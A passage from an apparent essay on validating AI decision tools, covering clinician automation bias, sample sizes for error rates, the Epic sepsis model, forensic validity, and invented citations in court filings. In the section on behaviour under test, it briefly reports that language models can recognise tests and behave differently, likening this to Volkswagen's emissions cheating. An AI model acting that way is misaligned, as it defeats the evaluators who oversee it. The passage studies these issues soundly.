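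The check can also fail because the advice is not independent of the person checking it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers added a clinician's thoughts to each case before asking 21 models for possible diagnoses. Expert input improved the average ranking of the correct diagnosis in 20 models, and misleading input worsened it in 17. A doctor who describes a case in terms of the wrong disease may therefore get that disease back as a diagnosis and feel reassured. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted self-diagnosis, describes a pathology experiment in which AI advice that matched a pathologist's flawed estimate reinforced it. Time pressure weakened the effect, which is evidence against the FDA's assumption that urgency makes automation bias worse, though one experiment on estimating tumour content cannot establish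 what happens in an emergency room.

Doctors also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74. The model alone scored 16 points above the unaided group. At Penda's clinics in Kenya, too, clinicians often ignored advice that reviewers thought sound. Professional review therefore loses some of the benefit of good advice, as well as letting bad advice through.

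### Explanations as a safeguard

The FDA's answer to automation bias is to give the doctor reasons along with the recommendation. Experiments only weakly support this approach. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. This is not very surprising, because a language model can argue just as fluently for a wrong diagnosis.

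Researchers have found that a language model's stated reasons sometimes match what produced its answer but often omit or misdescribe it. This matters less when a doctor can check those reasons. If a chatbot recommends a lower dose because the patient's kidneys are failing and cites a guideline, the doctor can look up the kidney results and the guideline. If both support the lower dose, the recommendation is sound however the model reached it. But this output check does not protect the patient if the explanation leaves out a problem, such as another drug that makes even the lower dose dangerous.

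### How good the check has to be

A doctor's review does not have to be perfect, but the worse it is, the more the tool's own error rate matters. Suppose that doctors working alone get 10 per cent of cases wrong. When the tool is right, it corrects half of the cases they would have got wrong. When it is wrong, it misleads them in 40 per cent of the cases they would have got right, somewhat worse than the pathologists' minimum of three in ten. If *w* is the proportion of the tool's advice that is wrong, and the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the doctors' own, their error rate with the tool is

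10 − 5(1 − *w*) + 36*w* = 5 + 41*w* per cent.

The tool helps only if *w* is below about 0.12. Finding out whether it is requires a test, which the exemption was supposed to make unnecessary. If doctors instead check so well that wrong advice misleads them in only 5 per cent of the cases they would have got right, their error rate becomes 5 + 9.5*w* per cent, and even a tool that is wrong half the time would help slightly. (All these rates are invented, apart from the comparison with the pathologists.) The exemption therefore makes sense only where checking is nearly reliable, because elsewhere the gatekeeper still needs to know the tool's error rate.

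### Which tasks the exemption fits

Defenders of this exemption have a good practical case. Doctors need new drug warnings quickly, and a regulator could not review every update to every program that delivers them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Validating a cheap tool can also cost more than the tool will ever earn. Penda's model was very cheap, and even a large trial could not establish whether it helped.

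One argument for the exemption rests on professional responsibility. Doctors have always used textbooks and asked colleagues without anyone measuring the error rates of either, and they are trained to weigh advice and are accountable for the result. Gaube's experiment partly supports this, since bad human advice did as much damage as bad advice labeled as AI. But responsibility only gives doctors a reason to check advice, and they may still be unable to do it. The physicians in Pakistan were trained, could choose whether to use ChatGPT and could overrule it, yet the planted errors still lowered their scores.

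The exemption fits best when the doctor can quickly check the advice against a source that does not depend on the tool. Warnings about drug interactions, reminders of an allergy in the patient's record and alerts about duplicate tests all qualify. So does a treatment recommendation that links to the relevant page of a guideline, if the doctor has time to open it. A benefits officer can make a similar check when software reports that a claimant's address differs between two forms.

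The diagnostic chatbot is a mixed case. If it suggests a disease the doctor overlooked, she can usually order a test, and a bad suggestion leads to an unnecessary test and some worry. If it reports that nothing serious is wrong, she may order no test and never learn of the mistake. An untested chatbot is therefore much safer for adding possibilities than for ruling them out. The FDA could draw that distinction in its rules but currently does not.

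Risk scores fit the exemption worst. A doctor who reads that her patient has a 14 per cent chance of a heart attack can confirm his weight and blood pressure, but she cannot tell from examining him whether the true figure is 14 or 30. She would need to know the outcomes of many similar patients. The FDA's decision not to oversee some of these scores is hard to reconcile with the idea of independent review, because the doctor would be relying on validation studies that no one at the agency has examined.

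## Measuring whether a system's error rate is low enough

When users cannot check an output themselves, as with a heart-attack risk score, the gatekeeper needs to know how often the system is wrong, and the proponent has to measure it.

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that recommends whether to pay or refuse disability claims. It should first specify the intended use, for example new claims from adults on the current form, with an officer making the final decision. It then has to define an error, and it should count wrongful refusals and wrongful payments separately because they do different harm. It also has to choose between counting errors per claim and per output, because a program that rescores every claim each night can get most scores right and still get most claims wrong at least once. Next, the agency sets the highest error rate it can tolerate, which depends on how often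 its officers are wrong and how much harm each kind of error does. It should do this before anyone sees results, since a disappointing figure is easier to excuse once the agency has paid for the software.

The agency then draws a random sample of the claims that the intended use covers, rather than using a batch that the developer picked or one from a single well-run office. Experienced officers work out the right answers without seeing the software's recommendations, and the developer does not see the claims until the test is over. Because an officer makes the final decision, the agency should also test how well officers decide claims when they use the software.

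Finally, the agency calculates an upper bound, the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with the results, because a system can make no errors on a small test by luck. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), gives the example of a study with no false positives in 25 tests, where the true rate could still be as high as about one in nine.

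### How many trials are enough

Let *p* now stand for the software's true error rate, and suppose that the trials are independent. The chance of getting one claim right is 1 − *p*, so the chance of getting *n* claims right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of *p* or more with 95 per cent confidence, the agency makes *n* large enough that software this bad would get through without an error at most 5 per cent of the time:

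(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the smallest sufficient number of trials:

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

For an error rate of 1 per cent, this is −2.996/−0.01005, or 298.1, so the agency needs 299 error-free trials. For 0.1 per cent it needs 2,995. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the upper bound after *n* error-free trials is about 3/*n*.

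| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error | Errors a day at this rate in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 47,437 | 1 |

One error in 299 trials raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1 to about 1.6 per cent. To rule out an error rate of 1 per cent despite that error, the agency would have needed to test 473 claims. It can't add another 174 after seeing the error, because that gives bad software a second chance to pass. Software that is wrong exactly 1 per cent of the time would pass this two-stage test 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5. The agency should therefore fix in advance the number of trials and the number of errors it will allow.

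At 10,000 decisions a day, an error rate of 0.1 per cent means ten wrong decisions daily and 3,650 a year. The 2,995 claims needed for the test arrive in less than a third of a day at that volume, but working out the right answers would take about 1,500 hours if an officer spends half an hour on each claim.

Small tests also keep out good software. If the true error rate is 0.5 per cent, half of what the agency can tolerate, the software has only a 22 per cent chance of passing a test of 299 claims with no errors allowed. A larger test reduces these false exclusions without letting in more bad software. If the agency tests 3,000 claims and allows up to 20 errors, software with a 1 per cent error rate still passes less than 5 per cent of the time, but software with a 0.5 per cent error rate passes about 92 per cent of the time.

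The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test, not the probability that a system that passed is good enough. If a developer submits twenty different versions, each just bad enough to have a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Gatekeepers should therefore require developers to register each test before running it and to report every result. The confidence level is also a choice. A court that read "more likely than not" in Rule 702 as 50 per cent confidence would need only 69 error-free trials to rule out an error rate of 1 per cent.

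### Failure rates too low to test

Testing works much less well when a single failure could kill hundreds of people. If software controls an aircraft and must fail less than once in a billion hours, the same shortcut requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different method. They concluded that an observer with no prior view of a program's reliability, after watching it run for *t* hours without failing, should give it even odds of running for another *t* hours without failing. Even odds of a billion hours without a failure therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, which would take about 114,000 years, or 114 years with a thousand copies running at once.

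A limit of one failure per billion hours isn't excessive. Littlewood and Strigini note that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has several systems this critical.

Engineers usually propose filling the gap with other kinds of evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found each weaker than it looks. A company's record helps only a little. If ten earlier products built by the same method all met the requirement, an observer with no prior view should give the next one an 11/12 chance of meeting it, which leaves far too much doubt. Removing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures tend to show up first. In one command-and-control system, nearly twelve times as much testing made the average time between failures less than four times as long.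 Two versions of a program written by separate teams fail together more often than they would by chance, because some inputs are hard for everyone. A mathematical proof covers only a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong.

A very strong prior belief could make up for limited testing, but the conclusion would then rest almost entirely on that belief. In one example, an observer tests a program for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have more or less believed it before testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate such reliability.

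Most decisions about benefits, bail or diagnosis do not need this level of reliability, because the people who make them now are wrong far more often than once in a thousand cases. Ordinary testing can show whether a system does better than that. The limit on what testing can show matters for AI that controls dangerous equipment, or that makes so many unsupervised decisions that even a very rare error becomes likely. Requiring a measured error rate in those cases would exclude every system, but a few thousand error-free trials would provide almost no information about the failures that matter.

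### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Hospitals often have enough cases for a good test but install software without running one. The best-known example is a model that hundreds of hospitals adopted from Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to more than half of US hospitals. The model scored patients every 15 minutes on their risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can kill quickly.

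Epic reported good discrimination, meaning that the score separated patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. The usual measure is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researchers there got 0.63 when they tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital from 2018 and 2019.

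The alerts also performed poorly. At the threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity (the share of real cases caught) of only 33 per cent. It raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It did catch 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That figure is the closest to what a hospital wants to know, because it counts the patients for whom the model might have improved on the care they already got.

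Much of the gap between the two results came from different definitions of a right answer. Epic used billing codes to identify sepsis cases and dated onset to when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had in effect built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. A model can score well on that test by detecting signs that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

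The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reviews outside evaluations in which discrimination ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. A single published figure would have been too high or too low for most hospitals.

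In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Its discrimination was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. The comparison somewhat favours the new version, because Epic trained it on the same clinical definition of sepsis that the researchers used to score it, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes. Even so, the improvement is large and suggests that outside testing can improve products as well as keep out bad ones.

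The new version still needs testing in each hospital. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set its alert at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare at 37. Between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged at those thresholds had sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted each score above the threshold instead of each patient, only 2 to 4 per cent came within four hours of sepsis.

In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the old version. Under default exclusion, a hospital would have had to run such a study before relying on the model. A large hospital can do that from stored records, but a small one would struggle, because measuring a sensitivity of around 60 per cent to within five points takes about 370 sepsis cases, or some 12,000 patients at a sepsis rate of 3 per cent. Small hospitals could pool their data if their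 patients are similar.

### Rare cases, leaked answers and behaviour under test

A low average error rate can hide a high one in a small group. Suppose that one disability claim in 200 comes from someone who is dying, and the agency's software gets all 2,995 test claims right. At 95 per cent confidence, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.1 per cent for all claims but 18 per cent for dying claimants, because only about 15 of the test claims are theirs. To lower that group's bound to 1 per cent, the software would have to get 299 of their claims right, and the agency would have to go through about 60,000 claims to find that many. The agency should collect extra examples from any rare group that an error would hurt badly, and report that group's error rate separately.

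Developers can also unintentionally overstate accuracy if the training data included the test items or very similar ones. The system may then reproduce answers it could not have worked out. Such overlap is hard to rule out for language models trained on much of the internet. The safest test uses cases that arose after training ended or that nobody outside the test has seen. Even then, the result applies only to the version tested.

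A system or a person may also do better in a test than at work. The fingerprint examiners in the studies that PCAST reviewed knew that researchers were testing them, so their error rate in real cases may be higher. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. Researchers have found that language models can often tell a test from ordinary use and sometimes behave differently when they do, even if nobody planned it. The best safeguard is to mix cases with known answers into normal work, so that neither the system nor its users can pick them out. This is hard to do when the correct answer takes months to emerge.

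### One correct answer and consistently correct answers

People often try to show that a chatbot can do a task by asking it to do the task once. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) measured how little that establishes in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four, each with one original and three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

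The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get a whole family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models did this for 85.8 per cent of families on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, did it for 92.4 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers but 29.4 points behind on whole families. Nearly every model could get at least one answer right in almost every family, so a demonstration would have made them all look capable.

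The figure a gatekeeper needs depends on the intended use. If the agency runs its software once per claim, it can use the single-try rate to estimate how many claims will go wrong. Consistency matters when a task has many steps that must all succeed, or when two claimants with the same facts should get the same answer. It also matters when a judge tries out a tool in court, as Schopf did with Copilot in *Weber*, because a few good answers are weak evidence that the tool is reliable.

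Kelly and colleagues found that about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right. Running a model several times and taking the most common answer would therefore fix only part of the problem. Using a different model may not help much either, because the models often got the same question wrong. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Littlewood and Strigini described the same pattern in separately written programs.

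The results also show that the sample-size formula can't treat every answer as an independent trial when errors are clustered. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had fallen at random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8 per cent would have given it only about a 70 per cent chance of 16 correct answers in a row. It did much better because its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions. This clustering also widened the margin of error, which the researchers put at 1.5 points either way. With 3,264 independent answers, it would have been about 0.5 points. The model's 3,264 answers were therefore equivalent to fewer than 400 independent ones. Similarly, an agency that tests 30 claims ten times each can't count the results as 300 independent trials.

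These percentages don't estimate how often the models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model from an earlier set had got wrong. That makes the exam harder for AI than ordinary work would be. People also made mistakes, with individual raters, working without tools, getting 90.8 per cent of the original questions right. The researchers also had difficulty writing a reliable answer key. Of the 251 families that passed a check with human raters, they dropped 115, mostly because a question was ambiguous, a variant had changed the task or the supposed answer was wrong. An agency that tests software on claims should expect errors in its own answer key, and should have a second officer review every disagreement and a sample of the agreements.

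The researchers published about a fifth of the questions and withheld the rest to keep them out of future training data. A regulator could do the same with a bank of test cases, though it would need to keep adding new ones.

### Valid in principle and valid in the case

Forensic scientists faced similar problems before AI. In the 1990s and 2000s, DNA tests cleared people whom juries had convicted partly on expert comparisons of hair, bullets or bite marks. When the FBI used DNA to recheck hair comparisons from its own cases, it found that 11 per cent of the pairs its examiners had matched came from different people. PCAST responded by drawing a distinction that also applies well to AI.

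A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels appropriate to its use. It has validity as applied if the person using it can apply it reliably and did so in the case at hand. PCAST linked the first to Rule 702's requirement that methods be reliable, and the second to the rule's requirement that the expert apply them reliably to the facts.

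DNA software shows why both are necessary. In 2016, PCAST found that studies supported some programs for mixtures of DNA from up to three people, as long as the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 per cent of the DNA. A laboratory that used such a program perfectly on a mixture from five people would have gone beyond the evidence. For AI, validity as applied also requires the proponent to show which version of the system ran, what settings and prompts the user chose, and whether tests have shown that the user can spot its mistakes.

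PCAST allowed two routes to foundational validity. If a method consists of exactly specified steps, researchers can test each step. If it relies on an examiner's judgement, they have to treat it as a black box and measure how often many examiners get the right answer. A neural network is fully automated, so it would fall into the first group under PCAST's definitions. But its steps are millions of small calculations that mean nothing on their own, so testing them one by one is pointless. Gatekeepers should require black-box studies instead, as they would for an examiner.

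PCAST wanted more than one such study. It found only one good study of whether examiners can match ammunition to a particular gun, and concluded that the method fell short. That study's error rate was about one in 66, with an upper bound of one in 46. The two good fingerprint studies had upper bounds of one error in 306 cases and one in 18, which shows why repetition matters. A later firearms study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, covered 173 examiners and 8,640 comparisons, and found false positive rates of about 0.7 per cent for bullets and 0.9 per cent for cartridge cases. Roughly four in five examiners made no errors, so the average is a poor guide to how accurate the particular examiner in a case is.

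Many forensic organisations objected that experience, training and professional standards could also establish that a method works. PCAST (2017) replied that none of them had named an alternative to testing that could establish this for a method based on judgement. The Department of Justice said that PCAST had overlooked numerous studies, but later told PCAST that it had none to add. PCAST was right that testing is needed, and the same is true when a software company offers certificates and a description of careful engineering instead of an error rate.

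A study's design can matter even more than its size. In some firearms studies, the gun that had fired each bullet was always among the options, so examiners could find it by elimination. According to PCAST, such studies understated false positives and inconclusive answers more than a hundredfold. A facial recognition test has the same flaw if the right person is always in the database.

### What to do with inconclusive answers

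A forensic examiner may say that two bullets match, that they do not, or that the comparison is inconclusive. Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs of bullets from different guns. They wrongly declare a match in 10 cases, correctly rule one out in 300 and call 690 inconclusive. The false positive rate is 1 per cent of all comparisons but 3.2 per cent of the conclusive ones. If inconclusive answers count as errors, the error rate is 70 per cent. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* describes how researchers have recalculated earlier studies' results under different assumptions like these, and links the dispute to the error-rate factor in *Daubert*.

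PCAST would give juries the error rate among conclusive answers, because prosecutors rarely rely on inconclusive ones. It gives an extreme example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. An error rate of 1 per cent across all tests would be technically correct, but every conclusion the method reached was wrong.

In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) defended a different treatment of inconclusive answers in their study of handwriting examiners. A critic had accused them of effectively counting these answers as correct. They replied that inconclusive answers did not count as errors in the false positive rate but did not count as correct in the true negative rate either, and that they had also published the rate the critic preferred. This is a fair defence of the study as a whole, but a lawyer who quotes only the lowest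 figure will still mislead a jury.

An inconclusive answer may be the right response to a badly damaged bullet, but it may be a mistake if most competent examiners would have reached a conclusion. *Blind testing in firearms* compares such answers to the detection limit of a chemical test but adds that they can point to an error in the analysis. In *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) propose assessing separately whether the examiner followed the method and how well the method distinguishes matching pairs from non-matching ones. This removes much of the dispute over whether "inconclusive" is correct. It works less well when a method's instructions are loose, because almost any answer then conforms to them.

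The simplest solution is to publish the count of each answer separately for matching and non-matching pairs, and let the gatekeeper calculate the rate that fits the decision. A juror who hears that two bullets match needs to know how often examiners wrongly declare a match. An agency deciding whether to buy software also needs to know how many cases the software will leave for officers, and whether those are the hard ones.

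AI developers must also decide how to count cases where a system refuses, runs out of time or declines to answer because of doubt. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals and unfinished answers as failures. Counting them as correct would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on whole families from 63.0 to 67.4 per cent. In the sepsis study, Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and ignored the new model's scores from the first hour of care unless a blood count was available. This removed 30 per cent of sepsis cases from the test at Michigan. The model caught 60 per cent of the remaining cases, or about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases there.

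## Checking each output instead of the system

A system's error rate matters much less when someone can reliably check whether each output is right. Suppose a task takes a person an hour unaided, and a reliable check of the AI's answer takes 15 minutes. If the AI is right with probability *r*, and the person does the task from scratch whenever the check fails, the expected time is 15 + 60(1 − *r*) minutes, which is less than an hour whenever *r* is above a quarter. Even a system that is wrong 70 per cent of the time would save three minutes on average, without adding any wrong decisions. A gatekeeper can therefore admit an output that passes the check without validating the system.

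Checking each output works only if the check is reliable. If it misses some mistakes, as clinicians do when they review advice, the number that get through still depends on the system's error rate.

### From formal proofs to agreement among models

The strongest check is a formal proof. A proof checker is a program, such as Lean, that checks whether each step of a proof written in an exact logical language follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a chatbot wrote the proof. It usually takes seconds or minutes of computer time, while finding a hard proof can take a person years. Users still have to trust the core of the checker, which its designers keep small for that reason. They should also look at the list of axioms, because a careless or dishonest author can add the result itself as an axiom.

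A proof checker cannot confirm that the formal statement matches the question someone asked. Suppose a benefits agency wants proof that its software calculates arrears correctly. An engineer writes the requirement in Lean as "arrears equal the amount due minus the amount paid", using natural numbers, which cannot be negative. If a claimant was due £200 and received £250, Lean evaluates 200 − 250 as 0. The proof is valid, but the software reports a zero balance instead of a £50 overpayment. To catch this, someone who knows both benefits law and Lean has to read the statement. Writing and reading it can take far longer than deciding one claim by hand, so proofs make more sense for software that will decide thousands of claims.

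Redoing a calculation in trusted software can show that the arithmetic is right for the chosen inputs and formula, but not that those were the right ones. Redoing the *Weber* estimate from the same wrong starting date would have given the same wrong damages. For a simple sum, the check also takes as much work as the task. Checking takes far less work than the task when an answer is hard to find but easy to test. If an AI produces a timetable for 500 court hearings, a short program can confirm almost at once that no judge has to be in two rooms at the same time, though it can't confirm that the timetable is the best one.

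Looking up a citation takes a minute or two and shows whether the source exists. Someone has to read the source to find out whether it supports the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) adds that a real case may not support a legal claim if it comes from the wrong jurisdiction or period. Reading the cited cases is usually much quicker than doing the research unaided, but it won't reveal a contrary case that the AI left out.

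A physical measurement can be just as conclusive, within the accuracy of the instrument. If software estimates that a pipe wall has thinned to 4 millimetres, an engineer can check with an ultrasonic gauge, though the reading applies only to that spot on that day. The effort ranges from a few minutes with a gauge to surgery for a biopsy. If the engineer would otherwise have measured the whole pipe, the software saves money only by narrowing down where to measure, and then nobody checks the places it ruled out.

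An independent expert's review shows that a competent person either reached the same answer or found no fault with it. The review is stronger if the expert works out her own answer before seeing the AI's, but then it takes as much work as doing the task unaided. Reading the AI's answer first is quicker but makes her more likely to adopt its mistakes.

Checking whether models agree takes very little effort and is the weakest check. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested models on CaseHOLD, a set of passages from US court opinions that each cite an earlier case. The model has to pick the earlier case's holding (what the case decided) from a list. In one passage, Demir had replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and added "none of these" as an option. All six text-generating models chose the same wrong holding. Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is right.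 When Demir accepted the best text-generating model's answer only if another kind of model agreed, its wrong citations fell by half, although a person then had to deal with the disagreements.

### Invented citations in court filings

Citations are among the easiest AI outputs to check, but lawyers and litigants have often failed to check them. Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 Demir put the total at 2,203, of which 1,264 were from 2026. The other 939 were from earlier years, well above the 712 listed in December, so part of the growth comes from older decisions that Charlotin added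 later. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases in October 2026.

These counts are not error rates, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. In 933 of the 2,203 matters, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. A clerk who checked only whether each case existed would have missed those errors.

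Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in the database on 12 October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the part of 2026 then covered. The database records a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases and a payment of more than a dollar in 158. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest, in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, was $110,204.

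Some courts have gone beyond fines. In June 2026, a federal appeals court suspended the lawyers in *Lnu v. Blanche* from practising before it for six months. It wrote that it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they corrected their brief. A federal judge in New York ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Invented material has also reached cases where someone's liberty is at stake. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT made up police testimony, which the lawyer could have checked against the trial record.

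People who skip the check bear only some of the consequences. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* that the work passes to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. Lawyers who skip it often blame a lack of time, while people without lawyers may not know that AI invents cases and usually can't afford a commercial legal database. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, found that about half of the law firms involved were solo practices and another 40 per cent were small. Small firms also handle a lot of litigation, so this does not show that they are more careless.

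Opponents and courts do not always catch the problem either. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI to argue* (Amir, 2026) describes a case in which lawyers on both sides had used AI. Charlotin also lists a Québec arbitration award that a court annulled because the arbitrator had relied on nonexistent authorities.

A duty to verify is therefore weak if nobody has to show that they verified anything. Demir reports that Texas has proposed requiring everyone who signs a filing to state that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A better rule would make filers attach the page of each authority that supports their claim. They would have to find the page to attach it, and a clerk could check it quickly. The penalty for a bad citation should usually fall on the lawyer rather than the client's case. In AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted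 legal briefs* (2026), Charlotin says that some lawyers still win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits.

### How often legal research tools are wrong

Checking matters partly because models sometimes invent cases. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting prompts and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. About 25 per cent were false in early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23 per cent in GPT-4o from mid-2024 and 6.57 per cent in GPT-5.1 from late 2025. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22 per cent chance of containing at least one false citation at the GPT-4o rate and a 74 per cent chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. These models are now out of date, but the results show that newer models do not always produce fewer false citations.

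Companies also sell tools that search a legal database before answering. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65 per cent of their questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42 per cent. Those figures are also old. The researchers last updated the paper in May 2024, before the companies released their newer products, Protégé and CoCounsel, according to LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?*. Charlotin's database includes sanctions from April 2026 in cases where lawyers had used each of the newer products, so their output still needs checking.

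A later test gave much better results. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal AI products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 research questions. The lawyers averaged 71 per cent for accuracy and the four products scored 79 to 81 per cent, according to a summary on Xira. The two studies used different tools, questions and scoring, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes each study in this field as a snapshot of particular tools on particular tasks. *VLAIR*'s result is more useful to a gatekeeper because it includes lawyers as a baseline, but a tool that beats lawyers on average can still cite a case that does not exist.

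AI can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from old appeal briefs and added AI-written summaries of holdings, most of them wrong. GPT-5, with access to search tools, caught 84.4 per cent of the errors overall but only 52.8 per cent of the wrong page references. Its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were right. That share would probably be lower in ordinary briefs, where errors are rarer than in the test, in which about a quarter of the citations were wrong. A genuine case can also look invented if the checker's database lacks it, and *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) finds that reported error rates depend on what the database covers. Automatic checkers are a good first pass, but a person should look up what they flag and read the authorities that matter most.

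### The 3M expert and his ChatGPT prompts

A 2026 Texas trial showed how little an expert's signature on a report can establish, even though it is supposed to mean that a qualified person stands behind the contents. The manufacturer 3M had hired an expert, Autenrieth, to defend it in a lawsuit over a 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston factory. 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* reports that the explosion killed three people and destroyed roughly 200 homes.

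The lawyers paused Autenrieth's pre-trial questioning under oath for three hours while he gathered his ChatGPT logs. The logs ran to 350 pages, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). He had asked for an "exceptional" report showing that 3M was "0% at fault", and had uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked "what am I looking at?" The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 per cent of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026). He admitted on the stand that ChatGPT had written most of it but stood by his credentials, Irish Legal News reports.

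3M tried to have its own expert disqualified, but the plaintiffs called him to testify. The jury found 3M 30 per cent responsible and awarded $61.5 million, and 3M plans to appeal. The logs may have influenced the jury, but the verdict is weak evidence that they did. In May, a different Houston jury had cleared 3M over the same explosion (Martínez, 2026, *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion*).

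Autenrieth's prompts showed that he had asked ChatGPT for the conclusion before any analysis and may not have recognised the equipment, so his endorsement added very little to what ChatGPT had written. The prompts did not prove any particular sentence in the report false. A gatekeeper who accepts expert review as a check on an AI's output should require experts to keep their prompts and drafts and to explain their reasoning without the AI.

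Judges sometimes allow testimony from an expert who failed to check AI material. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) quotes a ruling about Dr Sawyer, whose report cited sources that did not exist. The judge let him testify because his opinions otherwise came from a reliable scientific method, and left the other side to cross-examine him about the sources. This is reasonable if his opinions are well supported without those sources.

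### Answering only above a confidence threshold

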